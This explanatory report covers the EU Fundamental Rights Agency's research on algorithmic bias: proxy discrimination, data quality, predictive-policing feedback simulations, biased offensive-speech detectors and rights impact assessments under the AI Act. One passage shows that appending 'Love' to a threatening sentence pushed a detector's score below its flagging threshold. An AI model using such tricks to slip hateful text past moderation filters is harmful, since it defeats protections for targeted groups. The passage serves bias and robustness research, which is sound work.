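# David Reichel and the EU Fundamental Rights Agency on algorithmic bias and fundamental rights

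## David Reichel, the Fundamental Rights Agency and the case for checking data

David Reichel heads the Data and Digital Sector of the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), a research and advisory body in Vienna. The sector does most of FRA's work on artificial intelligence (AI), data protection and online content moderation. According to a 2025 biography published by the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum (IGF), he coordinated and co-authored several of the agency's reports on AI, including "Getting the future right" (2020) and "Bias in algorithms" (2022). The reports cover software that helps decide who gets a job interview or a benefit, or whom the police visit, and how to tell whether it treats some groups worse than others.

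In EU usage, fundamental rights are the legally binding rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. They include data protection, non-discrimination, good administration and an effective remedy. FRA's *Bias in Algorithms* (2022) describes a Dutch scandal that came to light in 2020. The tax authorities used algorithms that wrongly labelled around 26,000 parents as childcare-benefit fraudsters, who then had to repay large sums. A disproportionate number of the parents had an immigration background, and the data protection authority found the data processing discriminatory.

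### The agency and the researcher

The EU founded FRA in 2007, and its staff includes lawyers, social scientists and statisticians, according to FRA's *Who we are* page. Under its founding law, *Council Regulation (EC) No 168/2007* (Council of the EU, 2007), FRA replaced an older centre that monitored racism and xenophobia. Its job is to collect "objective, reliable and comparable information" on fundamental rights and to analyse why authorities fail to respect them. The Council widened the mandate in 2022. Riehle's *FRA's Amended Regulation into Force* reported that FRA could now start its own work on police and judicial cooperation in criminal matters. This is relevant here because some police forces use predictive software.

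FRA has no enforcement powers, so it cannot fine a company or order a ministry to switch a system off. Molnár (2026) writes in *The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights* that FRA also depends on the EU institutions to ask for its input on draft laws, and that it has less money and fewer staff than other EU agencies in justice and home affairs. Molnár is a senior legal researcher at FRA, though he wrote in a personal capacity. Because of these limits, FRA has to persuade people with evidence, which partly explains why so much of its work on AI is about method.

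Reichel came to algorithms from migration statistics. Before he joined FRA in 2014, he worked in the research department of the International Centre for Migration Policy Development, also in Vienna. The publication list on his website goes back to 2008, and much of it concerns whether official data support the conclusions people draw from them. In 2010 he evaluated how an Austrian labour-market database recorded citizenship. In 2011 he and Albert Kraler examined what could be learned about irregular migration from the available data, and in 2017 he and Laura Morales studied how to survey immigrants when there is no list to sample from.

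He has also taught for years at the University of Vienna and elsewhere. CPDP, a conference on computers, privacy and data protection, describes his subject as methods of empirical data analysis, and an undated speaker biography, *David Reichel*, mentions courses on quantitative methodology. At FRA he was first a project manager responsible for the research on AI and content moderation. *David Reichel*, a profile by the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), gives him that title. He was head of sector by 2025 and still held the post in March 2026, when he gave a talk in Vienna. On his website he mentions about 15 years of data analysis in the programming language R but does not call himself a statistician. None of these organisations does either, so "quantitative social researcher" is the safer description.

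### Rights as law, studied in concrete uses

Reichel (2024) began a lecture in Luxembourg on 9 July of that year by comparing ethical approaches to AI with approaches based on rights. His slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, note that fundamental and human rights are legal obligations. A company can adopt a code of AI ethics, interpret it loosely and drop it the following year, but it must comply with equal-treatment and data protection law, under which a person who has suffered harm can complain and a court can rule. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but more specific legislation applies parts of it to private firms.

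Reichel's other starting point was that people had discussed AI too abstractly and with too little evidence, so research should look at concrete uses. This follows from the legal point, because the law permits some interference with rights if it is necessary and proportionate, and FRA argues that only a concrete example allows anyone to examine whether it is. "AI in policing" is too vague to judge, but software that a particular police force uses to choose tomorrow's patrol routes has a purpose, affected people and an alternative to compare it with. FRA calls this a use case, meaning a specific application of a technology, for a certain goal, by a specified actor. Findings about one use case do not automatically apply to another.

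The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. It bans a few practices and sets strict duties for high-risk systems, including those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and social benefits. FRA (2025) singled out these two areas when it called for better assessment of high-risk systems. In *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für Grundrechte und Demokratie*, the slides of his Vienna talk, Reichel (2026) sorts the Act's duties by whether they fall on the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, or the deployer, who uses it in its own work.

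### Bias, discrimination and proxies

People from different disciplines mean different things by "bias", and FRA separates four senses.

- In law and the social sciences, bias is an inclination for or against people because of a protected characteristic, meaning a trait such as sex, ethnic origin or religion on which the law forbids less favourable treatment.
- In machine learning it can mean plain differentiation. A model that sorts oranges from pears needs a "bias" towards labelling round, orange things as oranges.
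- In statistics it is a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value. A sample of the population with too many men in it is biased towards men.
- In neural networks it is also the name of a constant term in an equation, which has nothing to do with fairness.

FRA focuses on bias in the legal sense, though it notes that statistical bias can also cause discrimination. Here, bias means a systematic difference in a system's outputs or errors that is associated with a protected characteristic.

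Bias of this kind is not always unlawful. FRA gives the example of an algorithm that picks the next song from a fixed playlist. It may well choose differently for women and men, but it is doubtful that hearing the same songs in another order counts as worse treatment. Some differences that do disadvantage people are justified, such as an age limit for a job that demands physical fitness. Discrimination is less favourable treatment that is connected with a protected characteristic and that the law does not allow. Nobody can tell from the code alone whether an algorithm discriminates, because that depends on how the organisation uses the output.

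The law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. It is direct when someone is treated worse than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, as when a system uses ethnic origin as an input and gives people lower scores for it. It is indirect when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a disadvantage. An organisation can defend such a rule by showing a proportionate justification. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) gives the example of a ride-hailing company whose facial recognition makes more errors for some groups. The company might argue that no other feasible method keeps passengers safe.

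FRA expects algorithms to discriminate indirectly more often than directly. The usual cause is a proxy, meaning seemingly neutral data that correlates strongly with a protected characteristic. Shoe size is a proxy for gender, and a name can be a proxy for ethnicity. In FRA's policing example, the proxy is neighbourhood. A force that sends extra patrols to areas where mainly minority residents live comes close to selecting people by ethnic origin, even though it has not used ethnic origin to select anyone.

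### Why deleting the sensitive column does not help

Reichel told the news agency AFP in December 2020 that a dataset without gender or ethnic origin can still lead to discrimination, because "there is a lot of information that can be linked to protected attributes". He said many people believe otherwise, and removing the protected characteristic from the data is a common way to try to prevent discrimination.

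In an invented example, a benefits office has 200 claimants, half from an ethnic minority and half from the majority. They live in two neighbourhoods of equal size, North and South. One claim in ten contains an error in each group and each neighbourhood. Last year inspectors checked 50 claims from North and 10 from South, so they found five errors in North and one in South. The office now deletes ethnic origin from its records and trains a model on the rest, counting every unchecked claim as correct. North appears to have five times as many errors as South, so the office decides to check everyone in North.

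| | Minority claimants | Majority claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Live in North | 90 | 10 |
| Live in South | 10 | 90 |
| Face a check under the new rule | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Minority claimants are now nine times as likely to face a check, although they make no more mistakes than anyone else. The office could delete the neighbourhood as well, but names or schools might then indicate ethnic origin, and FRA observes that the number of proxies is potentially limitless. Without data on ethnic origin, the office also cannot draw up this table, so it has no way of noticing the problem.

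A claimant who sues must first establish a presumption of discrimination, and can use statistics to do so. FRA says that no general threshold exists, but that a rule which disadvantages 85% or 90% of the people of one ethnicity would clearly be enough. The burden then shifts to the office, which might reply that neighbourhood predicts errors. The invented case is constructed so that this is false. In a real case, nobody would know the true error rate, and the main evidence would be the inspectors' own records, so the legal question would depend on data whose reliability is itself in doubt.

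### Two papers on data

FRA began working on AI in 2017 and held a meeting of academics, businesses, campaigners and policymakers in February 2018, according to its project page, *Artificial intelligence, big data and fundamental rights*. It published the first paper, *#BigData: Discrimination in data-supported decision making*, on 30 May 2018. The paper explained how automated decisions can breach the ban on discrimination in Article 21 of the Charter. It also said that an organisation may need to process data on protected characteristics to detect discriminatory outcomes. FRA repeated this point in 2022, and it applies directly to the benefits office, although when the law allows such processing is a separate and harder question.

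In a short version of the paper, FRA's *Big data, algorithms and discrimination* (2018), the agency called making algorithms fair "a daunting exercise". It said developers should check the quality of the data and be open about the data, code and logic, partly so that people can challenge decisions. It also recommended assessing the effect on fundamental rights, including how proxies affect the results, and involving statisticians, lawyers, social scientists, computer scientists, mathematicians and specialists in the field concerned in reviews. This advice is sensible but so general that an official could not learn from it what to look for when checking the quality of data.

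FRA published *Data quality and artificial intelligence* on 11 June 2019 to fill that gap. It complained that people who call for high-quality data seldom explain what they mean, and it borrowed an answer from survey research, where statisticians have long distinguished errors of representation from errors of measurement.

Data are unrepresentative when they cover the wrong people. FRA illustrated this with the internet, a popular source of cheap training data (the examples from which an algorithm learns its rules). In early 2018, 98% of the richest quarter of EU households had internet access, compared with 74% of the poorest quarter. About 11% of individuals, and 30% of women with little formal education, never went online. Only 56% of all individuals used social networks. These numbers are old and the gap was already closing, but the reasoning does not depend on them.

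A bigger dataset does not correct the bias that comes from leaving people out. Suppose 30% of internet users need a certain service, compared with 50% of people who never go online. If 11% of people are offline, the true share is 0.89 × 30% + 0.11 × 50%, or about 32%. Data from the internet will give about 30%, whether they cover a thousand people or a hundred million. More data reduce random error but not this bias, which is why FRA warned that a large but partial dataset can be wrong more consistently.

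Data can also fail to represent people in another place or at a later time. FRA cited *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 US case in which a defendant objected that a court had consulted a score for his risk of reoffending even though nobody had validated the software on Wisconsin's population. The state's Supreme Court found no violation of his rights, but it required reports containing such scores to disclose the software's limitations, including its comparison of defendants with a national sample. It also said the software needed constant monitoring as populations change.

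Measurement error, by contrast, occurs when data cover the right people but record the wrong thing. A lender that uses income to judge creditworthiness has to ask whether its income figures are accurate and whether income indicates creditworthiness at all. An employer who wants software to find "good employees" must first define them by something measurable, such as how often they arrive late. FRA's own example came from migration data, where nationality is often used as a proxy for country of origin but misses people who have since become citizens. People who label training examples add further error through their own mistakes and prejudices.

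Better coverage fixes the first error, but the second requires using a different variable or giving up on the prediction. The invented benefits office had no representation problem, because its records included all 200 claimants, but "recorded error" partly measured where inspectors had looked. Adding thousands more claimants from the same files would not have fixed this.

Data protection law caught little of this in 2019. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires accurate personal data, but lawyers usually take that to mean correct facts about each individual. Every entry in a dataset can be correct while the whole remains lopsided. FRA therefore proposed a set of questions as minimum guidance:

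- Where do the data come from, and who collects, maintains and distributes them?
- What information do they contain, and does it suit the purpose of the algorithm?
- Whom do they cover, and whom do they under-represent?
- Is any information missing, or do the data cover some people or units only in part?
- Which period and which places do they cover?

How much Reichel contributed to either paper is unclear. FRA published both under its own name, and the only reports his biographies credit to him by title are later ones. But he listed both papers as FRA's work in the Luxembourg lecture and put almost the same questions on a slide about the information an assessor needs.

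The questions are useful because non-specialists can ask them and because a supplier's inability to answer is itself informative. However, they don't set a minimum standard. FRA defined good data as "fit for purpose" and left users to decide how much error a given purpose can tolerate. The answers also depend on documentation, for which the field had no agreed standard in 2019. Article 10 of the AI Act has since turned part of the advice into law by making providers of high-risk systems responsible for the quality, relevance and representativeness of their data. But FRA did not think that checking the data was enough. How an algorithm works and how well it predicts matter as much, and assessing them requires running the system and examining its output.

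## Two experiments on bias: simulated policing and offensive speech detection

FRA's *Bias in Algorithms*, published on 8 December 2022 (Pingen 2023, *FRA Report on Use of AI in Predictive Policing*), describes two experiments on bias. FRA designed the research, a consortium of data scientists and lawyers led by Rania Wazir carried it out, and FRA then did further analysis and wrote the text. In one experiment, the researchers simulated software that directs police patrols. In the other, they trained detectors of offensive speech and checked whether they flagged harmless sentences about some groups. FRA's press release, *Test algorithms for bias to avoid discrimination*, presented the research as the agency's first hands-on evidence of how biases develop.

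The team built simple policing and speech detection systems for the experiments rather than testing products in use, because most such products belong to companies that do not disclose how they work. This made the results less realistic, but in the policing simulation it let the researchers set the true crime rate, which auditors of a real police force never know.

### Simulated policing

In a feedback loop, a system's predictions change the data later used to update it. In policing, victims or witnesses report some crimes and patrols see others. Both enter the police records, which an algorithm uses to predict where crime will happen, and the police send patrols there. The patrols then see more crime in those places because they are there to see it, and the next prediction uses what they saw. Residents' reports don't depend on where patrols go, at least in the simulation.

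The team simulated the crimes but took some settings from real data. For example, it set the reporting rate at about 20%, in line with German and Spanish surveys of crime victims, and then varied the rate to see what changed.

The simplest simulations had two districts with equal crime. One began with 20% of the patrols and the other with 80%. When the police divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 20/80 throughout, so the original error persisted without growing. The team then replaced the proportional rule with naive Bayes, a simple machine learning method that estimates probabilities from past records. After about 40 weeks, the model was sending every patrol to the district that had started with 80%. FRA calls this kind of loop "runaway".

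Even when the two districts began with equal crime and equal patrols, naive Bayes eventually sent every patrol to one of them. In ten such runs, this was the first district five times and the second five times. Some runs took 75 weeks to reach that point and one took more than 400. Since the districts were identical, chance must have determined which one got all the patrols. FRA attributes the concentration of patrols to machine learning models putting too much weight on small differences in their training data, including random ones. Logistic regression, another simple and common method, behaved in the same way.

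It would be wrong to conclude that machine learning causes the loop. The proportional rule also produced runaway loops once the districts differed in true crime and few or no victims reported it. An invented example shows why. Two districts have 100 crimes each per round. Residents report a fraction *r* of them, and patrols find more crimes where there are more patrols:

recorded crimes = 100 × (*r* + 0.5 × patrol share)

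The police then divide the next round's patrols in proportion to the crimes recorded in each district. If *r* is 0, they record 10 crimes in a district with 20% of the patrols and 40 in the other, so the split remains 20/80. If *r* is 0.1, they record 20 and 50, and the split moves to about 29/71. In the last two columns of the table, patrols start evenly split, but the second district has 110 crimes instead of 100.

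| Round | Equal crime, *r* = 0 | Equal crime, *r* = 0.1 | 100 v 110 crimes, *r* = 0 | 100 v 110 crimes, *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20/80 | 20/80 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| 1 | 20/80 | 29/71 | 48/52 | 48/52 |
| 2 | 20/80 | 35/65 | 45/55 | 46/54 |
| 10 | 20/80 | 49/51 | 28/72 | 42/58 |
| 50 | 20/80 | 50/50 | 1/99 | 42/58 |

With unequal crime, the correct split of patrols between the two districts would be 48/52. Without reports, the ratio of patrols in the second district to those in the first grows by a factor of 1.1 every round, until almost all of them are in the second. With reports, the split stops changing at 42/58, which still gives the second district too many patrols. In FRA's simulation, some feedback loops ran away even at a reporting rate of about 0.1, so the effect of reports must depend on other settings, such as how many crimes the patrols add.

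*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) set out the mathematics behind this before FRA's report. It modelled the records as an urn containing red balls for one district and black balls for the other. Each day the police draw a ball and patrol the district of that colour. If they find a crime, they put the ball back with another of the same colour. If both districts have equal crime, the long-run mix is random, with odds that depend on the initial contents. An urn that starts with many balls will probably stay close to its initial mix, which fits the flat 20/80 line in FRA's run. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding crime in one district and 11% in the other, the model ends up sending all patrols to the second, with probability one. Adding residents' reports reduced the error but did not remove it.

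Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. By their estimates, the busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it received all of them.

They proposed a remedy known as downsampling, which is easy to apply because it changes only the data that enter the system. The police discard some of the crimes that patrols discover, and a larger share where patrols go more often. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B. If the police keep one in ten of the crimes they discover in A and nine in ten of those in B, the records for both districts grow at the same rate, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. In the Oakland simulation, downsampling brought the patrols close to the right split.

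However, the proof that downsampling works assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Street robbery is easier to see than tax fraud, and officers may look harder in places they consider dangerous. FRA varied the detection rate in its simulation. With no reports from victims, the simulation could send every patrol to the district with less crime if the crime there was easier to see. The district with slightly less crime could also receive the most patrols when true crime was nearly equal but residents of one district reported it more than twice as often as those of the other.

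A second simulation used 25 districts and a more elaborate algorithm, which assumes that a crime, like an earthquake, temporarily raises the risk of others nearby. The researchers who first published this model included a co-founder of PredPol, an American company that sold policing software. In the simulation, police sent five times as many patrols to hotspots, the districts with the highest predicted crime. True crime was the same everywhere, but five districts began with more recorded crime (50% more according to the main text, double according to the annex). After a simulated year, predicted crime had risen in those five districts and fallen in the other 20.

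The team then gave the algorithm historical records that matched true crime, based on car thefts in Berlin. The algorithm still overestimated crime in the districts with the highest rates. This is perhaps the most useful result of the policing experiment, because it means a police force could satisfy every question about historical data in FRA's 2019 list and still create bias through the way it uses the predictions.

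FRA tested three kinds of remedy: higher reporting rates, downsampling, and regularisation, a mathematical restriction that stops a model from making extreme predictions. It describes the results in general terms. Regularisation had some success, correcting the historical data alone did little, and a combination looked most promising. However, too strong a restriction makes the predictions useless.

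### Does this happen on real streets?

FRA acknowledges that the crime data are synthetic and that officers in the simulation never ignore a prediction. Human judgement might break the feedback loop, but officers may trust the software too much or see their prejudices confirmed by it. The simulation also does not include the ethnic composition of districts. It therefore shows how patrols can be sent to the wrong place, which could amount to discrimination only in a city where neighbourhood is a proxy for ethnic origin.

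Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, looked for the harm in actual arrests. They used a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day officers received a map with 20 target areas, each 500 feet square. Either an earthquake-type algorithm or a police analyst, assigned at random each day, chose the areas, and the officers did not know which.

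The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days. In the Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 66% of the Black, Latino and white people arrested on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. Officers made roughly twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts', but the algorithm's areas also had two to three times as much reported crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third.

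This is evidence against the claim that predictive policing always makes arrests more biased, but much weaker evidence against the feedback loop. The algorithm used only reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, so arrests did not feed into its forecasts and the feedback that drives FRA's simulation was largely absent. The comparison was with analysts, who may have been biased themselves, and Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether arrests were already biased. They had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. They write that pessimism "may be warranted" if a system learns from arrests or from crimes that officers choose whether to pursue.

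Mohler is the PredPol co-founder mentioned above, and R Street's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that several of the 2015 study's authors, who reported the trial's crime results, had a financial stake in the company. R Street also reports that a randomised trial of a different predictive model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. Whether the software works matters legally as well as for police budgets, because a force must show that it achieves something to justify an unequal effect on minorities.

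Given the results of the simulations and the trial, it seems worth asking any police force what share of its training data comes from its own patrols. If nearly all of it comes from residents' reports, the feedback loop should be weak, though the data will still reflect differences in who calls the police. If much of it comes from drug arrests or street stops, the simulations are a good reason to demand tests before the system goes live and regularly afterwards.

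The same problem arises outside policing. A lender, for example, learns whether people repay only from those who received a loan, so it never finds out which refusals were mistakes. FRA recommends keeping a source of fresh data that the model's predictions have not influenced.

### Offensive speech detection

The second experiment examines bias present from the first day of use. Platforms use detectors to flag posts for deletion or human review, and a detector that reacts to the word "Muslim" will flag harmless posts by and about Muslims more often than other harmless posts.

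The team trained three types of model in each of English, German and Italian, using social media posts that people had labelled as offensive or not.

- Model 1 counts which words occur in a post and ignores their order.
- Model 2 combines a neural network with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers. The embeddings came ready-made from other, much larger collections of text.
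- Model 3 adapts a pre-trained language model of the BERT type, which also takes account of the surrounding words.

To test the nine models, the team wrote sentence templates such as "I am […]" and "I hate all […]" and filled the gaps with terms for different groups. This produced over 7,300 English sentences, about half of them offensive. The German and Italian sets were each twice as large because most of the terms have a masculine and a feminine form in those languages. Each model scored every sentence in its language, which gave over 110,000 predictions. Because only the group term changes between two versions of a sentence, any difference in their scores must come from that term.

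The main measure was the false positive rate, which is the share of sentences the researchers considered harmless that the model flagged as offensive. Averaged across the three English models, it was 60% for sentences with terms for Muslims, 51% for "gay" and 38% for "Jew". It was very low for most other groups.

The English models gave "I am Muslim" an average offensiveness score of 72% and "I am Christian" a score of 5%. The Italian models scored the feminine form of "I am Muslim", "sono musulmana", at 90% and the masculine form, "sono musulmano", at 78%. Reichel used these examples in his Luxembourg lecture, with the Italian pairs illustrating intersectionality, meaning that a bias can depend on a combination of religion and gender. But the masculine form of "I am Jewish" scored higher than the feminine, and gender made very little difference when averaged over all sentences.

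The bias came partly from the labelled posts. "Muslim" appeared so often in offensive posts that the word became a sign of offence. This may have been because the people who collected the data had searched for hatred against Muslims. More advanced models did not reliably fix the problem. The ready-made embeddings raised the false positive rate for "Jew", and model 3 gave "I am Jewish" a score of 86%, while the two simpler models gave it less than 10%. A company that builds a detector on someone else's language model can therefore introduce a bias that is absent from its own data.

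These detectors are also easy to fool because they react crudely to single words. One English model scored "Kill all Europeans" at 73%, but adding "Love" at the end lowered the score to 45%, below the 50% threshold for flagging.

The English models missed only about 11% to 20% of the offensive sentences about Muslims, gay people and Jews, compared with about half for most other groups. Raising the threshold for flagging posts would flag fewer harmless posts about Muslims but also miss more abuse aimed at them. FRA accepts that flagging nearly every post with the word "Muslim" might be tolerable if well-trained people read each one before acting, but if the software deletes posts by itself, the same error rate means that harmless posts are censored.

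### How far the speech results reach

The best English model classified 94% of ordinary test posts correctly but only 76% of the template sentences. The templates are short, artificial and unlike the training posts, and a sentence such as "I am Muslim" contains almost nothing except the group term for a detector to use. So the 60% figure is not an estimate of how many harmless posts about Muslims a platform would remove. The differences between groups are more trustworthy than the rates themselves, because every group's sentences were equally artificial.

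The German results deserve less weight because any average over the three German models includes Model 2, which correctly classified only 48% of ordinary posts. Its results also varied greatly when the researchers retrained it ten times, and they could not establish why.

Template tests can also reveal only the biases that someone thought to look for. If a word for asylum seekers is not on the list, the test cannot reveal a bias against people who use it. FRA recognised this and added one check using real posts. In English, the models wrongly flagged between 3% and 4% of the harmless posts least likely to be in African American English, and between 5% and 6% of those most likely to be. This gap is much smaller than the ones in the template test. It is also uncertain, because software guessed the dialect and the writers' ethnic origin was unknown.

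FRA's models were trained on posts collected between 2018 and 2020 and built on language models that are now several generations old, but the problem persists. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, found that every service it examined over-flagged text about Black, Muslim, Jewish and LGBTQIA+ people, particularly text about gay people. Like FRA, it traced this to a reliance on identity terms. It also found that the services had trouble recognising implied hatred.

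The more recent *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested hate speech detectors on text written by language models. On text about gay people, Google's detector Perspective flagged 87 hateful samples correctly and 508 harmless ones by mistake, so about 85% of its flags were wrong. (This differs from the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless samples flagged by mistake.) One of the harmless texts had a narrator who was glad to be gay. All but one of the detectors had trouble with text about gay people.

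Both studies concern dedicated moderation tools. A general-purpose language model of late 2026 can process a whole conversation and may well classify "I am Muslim" as harmless, but it could still treat groups differently in longer or more ambiguous posts. FRA's templates would be too easy a test of this. A useful one today would need real posts in several languages, labelled by members of the groups concerned.

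## Assessing the impact of AI on fundamental rights before it is used

Two years before it published the bias experiments, FRA asked public authorities and companies what they checked before they started using AI. Its report *Getting the future right* (2020) draws on 91 interviews with officials and company staff and 10 with experts, such as lawyers and people from supervisory bodies. The interviews centred on social benefits, predictive policing, health services and targeted advertising. About two thirds of the AI systems discussed were in use, and many of the others were still pilots.

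Interviewees used AI mainly for efficiency, and the vast majority mentioned speed, fewer errors or lower costs. Almost all had tested their systems in some way, but mostly for technical performance and compliance with data protection law. Someone at an Estonian company said that in testing "we looked at whether the system is profitable" and not really at the legal aspects. Everyone knew about data protection. Most realised that AI could discriminate, though they often discussed it only when asked. Their knowledge of other rights was limited.

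Even data protection assessments did not always cover the algorithm. In predictive policing, some organisations had assessed the system's underlying architecture but not the AI tool itself. One interviewee in financial services believed that the duty to assess covered the data but not the machine learning.

Some organisations had been careful. One authority had lawyers, accountants and data protection specialists assess a system for deciding benefit claims. It then let the system make about half of the decisions and raised that share in stages to about 95%. Another authority tried out software on the simplest applications for housing benefit and gave up, because the rules changed too often and the law provided no basis for using machine learning in such decisions.

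When the report came out, Reichel told AFP that people risked "blindly adopting new technologies" without first assessing their impact. FRA called on the EU to consider making a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) mandatory. An organisation carries out this structured assessment before using an AI system to establish whose rights the system may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. FRA wanted the assessment to apply to the public and private sectors, cover every right in the Charter, and be public as far as possible.

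### The five parts of an assessment

In his Vienna talk, Reichel divided a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) into five building blocks: describe the system, identify the people affected, assess and reduce the effect on each right, judge whether the remaining interference is necessary and proportionate, and provide a remedy. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out much the same steps with detailed questions. An invented example is a city that wants software to rank housing-benefit claims for checking.

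The city has 20,000 claimants and enough inspectors to check 1,000 claims a year. Its description of the system has to cover the purpose, the data (income, rent, household members and bank deposits) and what officials do with the ranking. Writing this down makes it clear that the city suspends payments, usually for six weeks, while it checks a claim. The supplier may not know this, and a wrong flag can cost a family its rent money.

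Next, the city works out who the software could affect, including claimants, their children and their landlords. FRA suggests considering groups such as older people, people with disabilities, ethnic minorities, migrants and women. The city notices that lone parents, most of whom are women, often receive irregular maintenance payments, which the software might mistake for undeclared income.

The third part takes the longest. For each right, the city asks how the system could interfere with it, tries to prevent or reduce the harm, and then rates how severe and likely the remaining harm is. FRA says every assessment should cover privacy and data protection, equality and non-discrimination, and the right to an effective remedy. Housing benefit also involves the rights to social assistance and good administration. The city can cheaply reduce the risk to the right to social assistance by continuing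 to pay people during checks.

The assessment needs a bias test to check for discrimination. Suppose inspectors check a random sample of claims by hand, and the city uses the results to estimate what would happen over a year. One claim in ten contains an error, both among the 4,000 lone parents and among everyone else.

| How the city picks 1,000 claims | Errors found | Correct claims checked: lone parents | Correct claims checked: others |
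|---|---|---|---|
| Software as delivered | 250 | 360 of 3,600 (10%) | 390 of 14,400 (2.7%) |
| Software without bank deposits | 230 | 216 (6%) | 554 (3.8%) |
| Comparing declared income with tax records | 220 | 162 (4.5%) | 618 (4.3%) |
| Random choice | 100 | 180 (5%) | 720 (5%) |

As delivered, the software wrongly flags lone parents almost four times as often as other claimants. Removing the bank deposit data narrows the gap and intrudes less on privacy, but the software then misses 20 more errors.

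The fourth part is the decision, where FRA asks whether the interference is necessary and whether the benefits justify the risks, including in comparison with ways of reaching the same goal without AI. The improved software finds ten more errors a year than a simple comparison with tax records, but sends inspectors to 54 more lone parents who have done nothing wrong. An affordable trial would be too small to confirm that the ten extra errors are real. On these figures, the city should not buy the software. The answer would be less clear if random checks were the only alternative, because the software would find 130 more errors than they would and wrongly flag only 36 more lone parents.

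If the city goes ahead, it has to tell claimants that software helps to select claims and provide a complaints procedure that works. When FRA discussed police software with members of the public in Spain, one asked how anyone could complain about a system without knowing it existed.

A real assessment would be harder, because the city knows who is a lone parent but probably has no record of ethnic origin. In 2020 a municipal official told FRA that data protection rules blocked access to the data needed to assess a model's fairness. The AI Act now lets providers process sensitive data, under strict conditions, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

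### How a FRIA differs from the assessments that already exist

Many organisations already carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The General Data Protection Regulation requires one when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. That wording is broad enough to cover discrimination, and Reichel's slides include a guiding question about whether the processing could lead to discrimination. In practice, however, DPIAs focus on data protection, and an AI system that uses no personal data does not need one.

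Article 9 of the AI Act separately requires the provider to identify and reduce a high-risk system's foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. But the provider of the housing-benefit software might not know that the city suspends payments, and the city might not know how the provider trained the model. Article 13 therefore requires providers to give deployers information about the system's accuracy, limitations and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups.

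| | DPIA | Provider's risk management | FRIA under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The organisation responsible for the data processing | The provider | Certain deployers |
| What triggers it | Likely high risk from processing personal data | Any high-risk system | Some uses of high-risk systems |
| When | Before the processing starts | Throughout the system's life | Before first use, with updates |
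| Outside involvement | The organisation consults the data protection authority if it cannot reduce a high risk | Usually none, as most providers in the listed sensitive areas certify themselves | The deployer notifies the authority of the results |

According to *Article 27*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, a FRIA complements the DPIA where the DPIA already meets some of the same obligations. The city can therefore reuse its answers about data and spend its time on the other rights. The DPIA is stricter in one respect, because an organisation that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the authority before it starts.

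### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 makes a FRIA compulsory for public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The requirement covers only high-risk systems in the sensitive areas listed in an annex to the Act, and excludes critical infrastructure and the detection of financial fraud.

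This is much narrower than FRA's 2020 call for an assessment before any AI system is used. A private company that uses software to rank job applicants usually needs no FRIA, although recruitment is a high-risk use and the software's provider must still manage the risks. Deployers must enter a summary of the FRIA in a public EU database, except in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, where people may find it especially hard to challenge a decision.

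The required content is also thinner. The deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

Neither necessity nor proportionality is on this list. The city could complete all six items without comparing the software with tax records. A DPIA covers necessity, but only for the processing of data. Article 27 also does not explicitly require measures to prevent harm, though FRA considers them an essential part of assessing the risks.

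The official template is still a draft, and the European Commission is accepting comments on it until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, notice of 16 November 2026). The Commission's AI Office wrote the draft with input from FRA and is looking for deployers to test it on their own systems. The draft follows the structure of Article 27, and deployers will have to use the final version when the duty takes effect in December 2027.

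### What providers and deployers do now

For its December 2025 report, FRA conducted 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. Of these, 11 were with providers, 10 with deployers, 5 with organisations that were both, and 12 with experts. They covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. FRA also heard from 18 members of the public in interviews or focus groups. It does not treat the sample as representative, and the numbers for each area are very small. In law enforcement, it interviewed one provider and two deployers.

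None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They were more aware of discrimination than the people FRA interviewed for its 2020 report, but nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Some may have been concerned about these rights without naming them. Several people in education, for example, worried that software would misjudge a child's reading ability.

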